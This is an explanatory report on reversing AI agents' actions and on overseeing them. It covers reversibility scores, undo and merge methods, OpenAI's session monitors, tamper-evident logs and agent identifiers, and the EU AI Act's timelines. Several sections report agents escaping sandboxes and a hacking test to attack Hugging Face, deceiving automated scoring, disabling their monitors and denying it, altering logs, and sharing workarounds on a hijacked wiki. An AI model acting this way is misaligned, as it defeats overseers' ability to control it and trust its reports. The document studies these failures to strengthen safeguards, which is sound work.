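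### POLAR's graded score

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues tested in simulated customer service, rates actions with a number from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the tools writes down how to reverse each one and how confident they are that the reversal works. An exact undo scores that confidence. Compensation scores less:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

For example, an action with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 for a cancellation fee scores 0.855. Any action with an irreversible effect on the outside world scores 0. An undo with several steps takes the score of its lowest step, so two steps at 1.0 and one at 0.855 give 0.855, and one step at 0 makes the whole sequence 0. POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80.

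POLAR's decimal scores suggest more precision than the method has. The 979 undo plans it accepted had only four different scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), so in practice it also sorts actions into a few classes. In one set of logged airline decisions, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced the share with an acceptable undo from 36.6% to 17.6%.

The scoring probably does not explain POLAR's improvement on airline tasks. Kang and colleagues also ran a version restricted to exact undos. The airline had none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it raised the average task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method.

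In practice, POLAR differs from Reversibility Classes mainly in how it handles an action with a bad rating. POLAR refused such actions, and nearly half of its 1,745 refusals were for effects on the outside world. Many of these were returns and exchanges, which customers often legitimately request. Waghmare and Sufi's program would ask a person whether to allow such an action. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that also asks for consent, but they have no reliable results for it.

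### Undo and later edits

As in Garcia-Molina and Salem's flight example, restoring a saved state can erase other people's later work. Suppose the shop keeps its returns policy in a shared file:

1. At 9:00, software saves a copy of the file, which gives customers 30 days to return goods.
2. At 9:05, the agent mistakenly changes 30 days to 90.
3. At 10:00, a colleague adds the new address for returns in another paragraph.
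4. At 11:00, the owner notices the 90 and restores the 9:00 copy. The 30 days are back, but the new address is gone, and customers will send their parcels to the old one.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this situation with four small text files and compared three ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious program checked whether the file had changed since the agent's edit and, because it had, left the mistake in place. A three-way merge worked best. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only what the agent changed. In all four files, it removed the mistake and kept the new paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

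The same thing can happen in a database. An agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and someone undoes the agent's work by removing the table. The colleague's row is lost, but a test that compares the database with its state before the agent acted would report a perfect recovery. In all these experiments the later edit was complete before the undo began, so they do not show what happens when a colleague is still editing.

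### Harm before the undo

An action is not necessarily safe for an agent to take without asking just because the agent's owner can reverse it. PocketOS got its data back, but the deletion had already disrupted its customers' business. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe a related problem that they call phantom compensation. For example, a company sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the company then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but it does not reverse whatever the supplier has done.

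The harm can also spread through the agent's own work. In another of their examples, one branch of a task reserves a room and another sends invitations naming that room. The agent then abandons the first branch and cancels the reservation. Cancelling is easy, but the guests now have invitations to a room the host no longer holds.

Waghmare and Sufi's definition of R1 excludes many such cases because it requires that no outsider has acted on the change. They also put changes to access rights and availability in R3. This makes sense even when one click would reverse the change, since an outsider can copy a folder's contents while it is wrongly open. The claim that reversible actions are safe is therefore most plausible under this strict definition, but few actions meet it. Only 31 of the 536 tools are in R1, and Sufi's review left one of them there.

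Even then, the definition protects only against what outsiders do. Suppose an agent wrongly sets the kettle count in a shop's private stock list to zero, so the owner orders 200 more. Nobody outside the shop has seen the list, and the owner can restore it in a second, but restoring it doesn't undo the order. The suggested policy of acting and then notifying a person helps only if the owner reads the notification before relying on the list.

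Irreversible actions are often harmless. A note thanking a customer for her order is R4, because nobody can take it back once she has read it. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes should not replace limits based on how much harm an action could do. A shop might reasonably let its agent send routine thank-you notes without approval but require approval for large changes to the stock list, even though it can undo only the stock changes.

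## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Reversibility Classes mostly assess one action at a time. But an agent that works for hours can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, and someone may have to read the whole session to notice the problem. OpenAI has a model read the sessions of the coding agents its staff use.

### Review after a session

OpenAI described the system in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. After an agent finishes a session, a reviewing model reads the session and grades any suspicious behaviour, and people handle the resulting alerts. In a later statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI cited the March post as one place it had reported early signs of agents using the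 internet in unintended ways.

OpenAI now also monitors agents that customers build on some of its models. According to its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions. It looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions where a mistake would matter, such as when the agent opens or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

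The monitor works asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for its verdict. Suppose a shop's agent starts sending the customer list to an outside address in ten batches, and the monitor sends an alert after the third. OpenAI can stop the other seven, but three have already gone. According to the guide, stopping a request "does not undo earlier actions". The automated reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can prevent even the first batch from leaving, because it holds each action at the edge of the sandbox until it has decided. However, later review can spend more time on a long record without slowing the agent down.

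OpenAI's ability to stop an agent depends on how the customer's software is set up. It can block the next step only if the software's requests preserve the conversation so that OpenAI can recognise a continuation. For some other requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the work. It does not monitor requests made through its Chat Completions interface.

A person then has to find out what happened. The alert gives at most a category of concern, not a transcript, so the customer must look up the affected work in its own records and compare it with the task. Users of ChatGPT and Codex get a fuller explanation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* directs them to a page of findings to compare with what they wanted. In both cases, OpenAI stresses that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong. It also advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential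 actions, because the monitor can miss problems.

### What the model's reasoning reveals

OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting, whereas Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier. The chain of thought often reveals the purpose of a step that looks ordinary by itself. For example, it may show whether a command that copies a file is part of a backup or a leak.

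The method works only while the reasoning stays informative. If developers reward a model in training for reasoning that looks well behaved, it may learn to omit the incriminating parts while still misbehaving. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A monitor for newer models therefore has to rely more on their actions.

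### The delay in July 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got this far before anyone noticed. OpenAI's monitoring was supposed to alert the researchers who ran the test, but it failed to do so. Because the agents were being evaluated and were not helping staff with ordinary coding, the case does not measure how well the March system works. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

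| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
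| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The alert came 11 days after the main attack began and three days after the victim announced it. OpenAI admitted that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. It says it now monitors agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely and has faster ways to stop a dangerous test.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

By then OpenAI had changed how it monitored an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a limited group of staff used it for other work, it did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company paused access to the model and what it changed before restoring access.

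Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people share their methods. The user had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, getting around its sandbox to do so.

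OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The disclosure did little harm, but if the submission had contained a trade secret, closing it would not have made the information secret again.

A monitor that judges each step separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the shop lets its agent read customer records, create spreadsheets and put files in a folder that a supplier can open. All three actions are routine. But if the agent copies customers' addresses into a spreadsheet and puts it in that folder, the shop has disclosed private data without anyone approving it.

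In OpenAI's example, a model solving a problem tried to get other systems' private solutions. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, and the model then found a way around the safeguard. OpenAI presents this as a case in which each step can look acceptable by itself, which is only partly true because the safeguard did catch the first attempt. But the safeguard lacked the history of what the model had tried, and a reviewer who knew about the block would have been suspicious of whatever came next. Claude Code uses that history in a crude way by returning to the user after three blocks in a row.

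Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. Yue's email agent had failed in a similar way when it lost her instruction to wait. OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the full sequence of steps so far (the trajectory) for signs that the model is evading a limit.

This monitor can pause a session in progress and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and the monitor's interventions. Pausing can prevent further steps but cannot undo the ones that aroused suspicion.

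Pausing a session may also bring back approval fatigue if most pauses are false alarms, and the user may not understand a step the agent took six hours earlier. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It has not said how often users let a session continue after a justified pause.

### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions with the safeguards than before, and judged all those it missed to be low severity.

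The result is encouraging but vague, because OpenAI gives neither the number of sessions nor the rates before and after. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so the two sets of actions were not the same. The sessions also came from known failures, and OpenAI had used such failures to improve the system, so the replay shows little about how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate either, so readers cannot tell how many harmless sessions the monitor would have paused.

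The "low severity" rating may also depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out and never ran. In another, the model looked around other machines without good reason and tried, but failed, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI might have rated these cases as more severe if it had graded them by what the model attempted.

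OpenAI said it had not observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It published that statement on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that agents in its hacking test had attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not contradict the statement, which concerned the staff's use of one model. But a lack of observed circumvention is weak evidence that none occurred unless the monitoring is good.

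Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed both the pause and the disclosure, but warned that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". A model trained against known failures may have learned to avoid only those. OpenAI says that improving on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures for this either. A stronger answer would identify what in the training produced the behaviour. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, has called for such investigations and, according to The Decoder, suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they affect the model's behaviour.

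### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's control

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during coding tasks, and that one of them had then denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the cause may be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which a model pursues its task too persistently without aiming to escape supervision. But OpenAI has not ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring, and says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

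The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Training the models to ask when an instruction is unclear might solve most of the problem if they were overzealous. But a model that tends to evade monitoring might behave well in tests and badly where it expects no monitoring. OpenAI is developing evaluations to measure that tendency and says it will make monitoring harder for models to disable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* adds that the company is assessing wider risks and plans stricter safety requirements.

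Under either explanation, the agent should not have been able to change its monitoring. If an agent cannot change its monitoring, the owner does not need to know why it might try. In a shop, for example, the agent that pays refunds should not also manage the alerts about unusual refunds. The owner should control those alerts from a separate account.

The separation is harder to maintain for coding agents because they change software, which may include the code that connects it to a monitor. A developer can run the monitor on a separate system and require a person's approval for any change to the connection. The separate system should also raise an alarm when it stops receiving data, since a monitor that is switched off looks much like one that has found nothing. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several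 cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, which exposed a gap in its oversight.

The agent's denial was no better as evidence than the confessions in the Replit and PocketOS cases, so an agent should not be the only source about its own conduct. The other evidence also has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, found that many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack took part in a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. Tamper-evident records can at least expose such changes.

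Earlier evidence had been more reassuring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company applied it. The October incidents make it harder to assume that companies will apply it.

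### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about OpenAI's monitoring comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 it released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out when it will publish cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which often involve other companies, take longer. Legal and security obligations can also delay publication.

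Deadlines help only after someone has flagged an incident, so they do nothing for cases the monitor misses. OpenAI employees also still settle any disagreement about disclosure. One of the first six reports covered behaviour dating back to October 2025, 11 months earlier.

OpenAI did not announce that it was working on a framework for disclosing misalignment until outsiders had exposed an incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms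 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

The researchers could do this because the agents had written to a public website, and Hugging Face could publish evidence from its own systems. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company's network, outsiders have only the evidence the company gives them.

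OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw reasoning, to analyze the Hugging Face attack. Their 91-page analysis found that the agents could already produce answers to their test and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Many reports had wrongly said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. But OpenAI limited the analysis to the week of 7 to 13 July, although the activities that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own 37-page report also left out the prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the instructions contributed to the attack.

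Earlier in the year, METR had carried out a broader check covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that internal agents at that time could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

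The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without the public finding out and could remove private information about itself. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

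Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these, and argued for expanding them. A legal duty to disclose incidents would make it riskier for a company to withhold one it knew about, but would not reveal incidents the company had missed.

A count of published cases is weak evidence about that second problem. If OpenAI reports 12 cases one quarter and six the next, its agents may be behaving better, its monitor may be missing more, or staff may have used the agents less. Outsiders would need to know how many sessions the monitor covered and how often it misses misconduct. An independent tester could measure the miss rate by planting known misconduct among ordinary sessions and counting how much the monitor flags, much as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's classifier.

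## Activity logs and agent identifiers

OpenAI's monitors read records that OpenAI keeps. People outside a company who are affected by its agent usually can't see such records, and may not even know whose agent it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures to give them more information: identifiers that mark an agent's actions, monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and co-authors, 2025) adds incident reporting, which collects information about potentially harmful events and responds to them, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions.

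### Who holds which record

Chan and colleagues distinguish the deployer, which runs an agent and offers it to users, from the providers of the tools the agent uses. In the kettle refund, the deployer might be a software company that hosts the agent, with the shop as its user and the payment service as a tool provider. The deployer can record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, but the payment service receives only the requests sent to it.

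| Record | Who would hold or read it | Question it answers about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The deployer attaches it, and the payment service reads it | Did an agent send this request, and which one? |
| Agent card, which adds details to the identifier | The deployer | Who runs and uses the agent, and what may it do? |
| Real-time monitoring | The deployer or the payment service | Is the agent breaking a clear rule now, such as a refund limit? |
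| Deployer's activity log | The deployer | What did the agent read and do before it paid? |
| Tool provider's activity log | The payment service | What happened to the money? |

An identifier can be a short line of technical information attached to a request to other software. For an image, it could be a watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove it. An identifier may reveal only that some agent was involved, but one that points to a particular agent helps much more in an investigation. For example, if several people report the same financial scam to a regulator and the transactions carry a specific identifier, the regulator can find the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

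Two logs of the same event can also be checked against each other. In UndoBench's lost-confirmation tasks, an agent's own log could show one confirmed charge while the payment service's log showed two.

The scheme mostly depends on deployers, and some agents don't have one. Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own hardware, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user might do so to avoid detection. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments, which use a lot of computing power, but they would miss a fraudster running one agent on a laptop.

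### A log entry for one refund

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $25 alone and up to $100 with an employee's approval. A useful entry for the kettle might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Mainly needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Handle today's emails under returns policy version 12 | Explanation |
| Evidence | Customer's email and photograph, order 5531 | Explanation |
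| Agent and model version | Agent refunds-02, software 4.1, model version of 3 November | Explanation and attribution |
| Authority | Refunds up to $100 with approval, granted by the owner on 2 November | Attribution |
| Approver | Employee 7 at 10:41:50, after opening the order and photograph | Attribution |
| Tool call | Refund $40 on payment 8812, sent at 10:41:52 | Explanation, attribution and undo |
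| Result | Accepted at 10:41:53 as refund 3071 | Explanation and undo |
| Earlier state | Payment 8812: $40 paid, nothing refunded | Undo |

With the policy's version number, an auditor can judge the refund by the rules that applied at the time, rather than by rules the shop adopted a month later. The model's version matters because an update can change how an agent handles the same instruction. If the refund turns out to be wrong, the approver field helps divide responsibility. An employee who opened the photograph and missed that it showed a different kettle made a different mistake from one who received only the agent's summary.

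A shop needs the refund number to cancel a refund while that is still possible, or the payment number and the amount to charge the customer again. A log can record the earlier state of a payment in one line, but for an edited file it has to hold the whole previous text or point to a saved copy. Recording the earlier state doesn't by itself make an action reversible.

Many record-keeping schemes serve only some of these purposes. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) proposes that companies keep track of their agents by recording each one's name, identifier, owner and permissions, along with its completed tasks and how long each took. These records are partly for billing. They would help the shop find out whose agent handled the kettle case, but they don't include the earlier state.

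OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software produces as it runs, has conventions for generative AI. The 2025 versions define fields for the agent, the model and the tool, but they make the details and result of a tool call optional because these can be sensitive. Without the optional fields, a shop might see that its agent used the refund tool but not how much it refunded.

### What a hash chain can detect

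A log is less useful if someone can change it unnoticed. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect by giving each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each new code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed code of 100.

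| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 7 × 100 + 40 = 740 | 740 |
| 2 | $25 | 7 × 740 + 25 = 5,205 | 205 |
| 3 | $60 | 7 × 205 + 60 = 1,495 | 495 |

If someone changes the second refund to $95, its code should be 275, but the log still has 205. They can replace 205 with 275, but then the third entry's code should be 985, and the log still has 495.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate that code too, and the chain will look intact again. The shop therefore has to give the latest code to someone else, for example by sending it to its accountant every evening. If the accountant received 495 and the shop's log later shows a different final code for that day, the accountant can tell that the log was changed without seeing any of the refunds.

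The toy formula is also far too weak for real use. Changing $25 to $1,025 leaves the last three digits at 205, so nobody would notice. Real systems use cryptographic functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it impractical to find a different entry with the same code.

Even a strong hash chain cannot show that an event was never recorded. If the agent also paid an $80 refund and its software wrote no entry, the three codes above would still match. The shop could find the missing payment by comparing its log with the payment service's list. A hash chain also cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. A chain would have helped expose the kind of log tampering that METR and Redwood Research found after the Hugging Face attack, but only for events the software had recorded before the agents altered the log.

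### The edit history of a German wiki

DseWiki, the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in 2026, had a detailed log but no agent identifiers. It is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers, run by Helmut Leitner. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers' own report, the agents had to look up facts online under time pressure. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

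| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents make their first successful edit on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and takes them for spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and the agents begin to message each other directly |
| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their final reports on the Hugging Face attack, which do not explicitly mention the wiki |
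| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings, and Leitner ends open editing |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident publicly |

Most of these dates come from the researchers, and Business Today (2026) supplies the moderator's. The moderator noticed the posts within about nine days of the first edit but didn't know what had produced them, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until late August. The public learned that OpenAI was the likely source 103 days after the first edit.

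Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen made the connection. According to *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026), they asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its answer included early wikis.

The edit history preserved what the agents had written even after the moderator deleted the pages, except for a few pages that were lost because DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters and another wiki the agents used saves only those of more than 100. Published totals differ because they cover different sets of posts and edits. Cornelißen lists about 18,000 posts across six wikis, more than 15,000 edits that Reuters reported for DseWiki, and 14,666 edits in the downloadable data, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

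### Names, addresses and identifiers

The log contained the names that the agents had given themselves. *Ars Technica*'s article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names. The number of agents may have been different, since one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one.

According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, about half of the names appeared to refer to OpenAI, but anyone can enter a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. There were also later visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Each clue is weak alone, but together they made a good case for OpenAI's involvement, which OpenAI then confirmed.

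With a reliable identifier, the moderator could have known on 2 June whom to contact. OpenAI's network software would have had to supply it rather than the agents, which chose their own names and sometimes impersonated the wiki's moderators. Some edits might still have lacked the identifier, because agents also connected through Tor, a service that hides where a request comes from.

The wiki's log was a tool provider's log, so it recorded what the agents wrote but not the instructions or reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI has. The researchers could not establish whether the task was part of training or a test. They believe OpenAI discovered the posts and stopped them, because activity collapsed a day after the first visit from an OpenAI address. OpenAI could confirm or refute this inference from its own logs. medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports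 OpenAI's reply that it had been transparent and had cooperated with third parties in good faith. The company also denied that its legal team had advised against an investigation.

Attribution has been harder elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. They could read the posts, but for most sites they could not tell who was running the agents. Much of what they found has not been independently confirmed. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

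In October another site operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported finding agents that it attributes to OpenAI. According to *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (Januschewsky, 2026), the agents had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened servers with millions of requests.

### What the wiki got back

The agents replaced DseWiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time it was restored. Most of the other clean-up work was deleting pages. The agents created about 4,584 pages, whereas the wiki had grown to only 2,640 since 2001. At the busiest point, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. One agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup whose title began with "ZZZ". Business Today reports that the clean-up took tens of hours and continued for five weeks after the edits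 stopped.

The researchers rebuilt deleted pages on a separate website as evidence, but this did not repair the wiki itself. Restoring the whole site to its 23 May state might have been much quicker, if Leitner had a suitable backup. Hardly anyone else still edited the site, so this would have erased little or no human work. On a busy wiki, it would have erased a lot, and the moderator would have needed a way to select only the agents' edits. Agent identifiers would make that much easier.

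None of this would have stopped the agents from writing again. Leitner now requires a password to edit the wiki, which had been open to everyone for 25 years.

### Tracing an error through an agent's memory

The wiki's pages were separate from the agents' own memories, where an agent can also save a false belief and act on it for months. Suppose the shop's agent misreads an email in March and saves a note that customers have 90 days to return goods. By June it has paid 40 refunds because of that note. Correcting the note prevents further mistakes, but to deal with the earlier ones, the shop has to know which refunds relied on the note.

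In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that carry saved information from one task to the next. They argue that each saved item should have a known source and limits on its use, and that its owner should be able to undo both the item and the decisions based on it. This requires linking each action to the saved items that influenced it. In the sample entry, the evidence field would have to list the note about 90 days as well as the customer's email.

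In a June 2026 survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found that researchers have paid more attention to how agents store and retrieve information than to how people can control, correct or remove it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. It covers mainly research, so it does not show how many commercial agents offer rollback.

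The survey also warns that summarising an agent's memory can remove an exact number or date that a later action needs. For the shop, this could be refund number 3071. The details needed to undo an action should therefore be kept in a log outside the agent's memory, where a summary cannot replace them.

### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to explain a refund also contains a customer's messages, purchases and perhaps photographs of her home. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of people's activities, the agents' logs reveal more about their users. Governments or deployers could use these logs for surveillance.

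The wiki case involved this tradeoff on a small scale. Public logs of network addresses helped the researchers identify OpenAI's visits, but the same logs expose ordinary visitors' addresses. collusion.wiki warns readers that the wiki will publicly log their addresses too. The researchers removed personal information from their copy and left out human activity, except the moderators' deletions.

Giving different people different levels of access can reduce the risk. A regulator might receive only monthly totals of the shop's refunds, and have to show a good reason before seeing a particular customer's record. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third party could judge such requests.

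Some business customers want no stored logs at all. Real-time monitoring can work without them, just as a chat service can block abusive messages without storing conversations, but it can find only problems that the monitor recognises at the time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job applicants. A bias may become apparent only after many decisions, and a company that kept no log would then have little to examine. Keeping logs for longer helps in such cases but also leaves private data exposed for longer. Some laws set a minimum retention period.

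Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing a customer's details from an old entry changes its code. The shop can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only a reference number in the chained log. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain, though doing so removes some of the evidence for why it paid.

Storage costs depend heavily on what the software saves. Because each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, saving every prompt stores the same text many times. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, each of which adds 2 kilobytes to the conversation. Saving only the new text takes 400 kilobytes. Saving every full prompt takes

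2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40,200 kilobytes

or about 100 times as much. Either amount is small for one session, but a company with thousands of sessions a day would notice the difference. Saving only the new text has one exception. When the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, the log should keep that version too. Otherwise an auditor could not check an explanation like Yue's, that the instruction to wait had been lost.

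### The model's stated reasons

A log can also include the reasons a model gave for an action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents, unlike people, can record their activities automatically and in detail, which makes their actions easier to follow in some respects. But even a complete list of actions does not show how the model chose them.

A reason the model records before making a payment is better evidence than a confession afterwards, because an accusing question can't have influenced it. An auditor can also compare the reason with the rest of the log. If the model wrote that the price matched the order, but the log shows that it never opened the order, the stated reason is false.

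The model's stated reason may fit the facts without being why it made the payment. The model might cite the photograph of the cracked kettle when it would have paid anyone who complained insistently enough. The shop could test this by rerunning the same model version on the same inputs without the photograph, in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone. If the model still approves the refund, the photograph was probably not decisive. The shop would have to repeat the test several times, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

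## The EU AI Act's rules on oversight and record-keeping

Companies don't have to adopt the logs and identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight and logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and from December 2027 at the earliest. Most of the agents described so far fall outside these requirements because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by how independently they work.

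The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. If the kettle shop buys a recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the shop would be called the user.

### Classification by use

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III, reprinted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

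Neither route to high-risk status depends on whether the system acts autonomously. A program that only grades exams is normally high-risk, while an agent with full control of a company's servers may not be. But when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it has to weigh how autonomously such systems act, whether a person can override them and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

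A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its provider must document the assessment behind this conclusion and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling broadly as automated processing that evaluates a person.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

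The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The law's stated reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

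Systems already on the market get more time to comply. If a vendor starts selling a recruitment agent in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling that agent without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Vendors update agents often, so this exemption may not last long. However, the Act has no specific rule on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

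### Human oversight under Article 14

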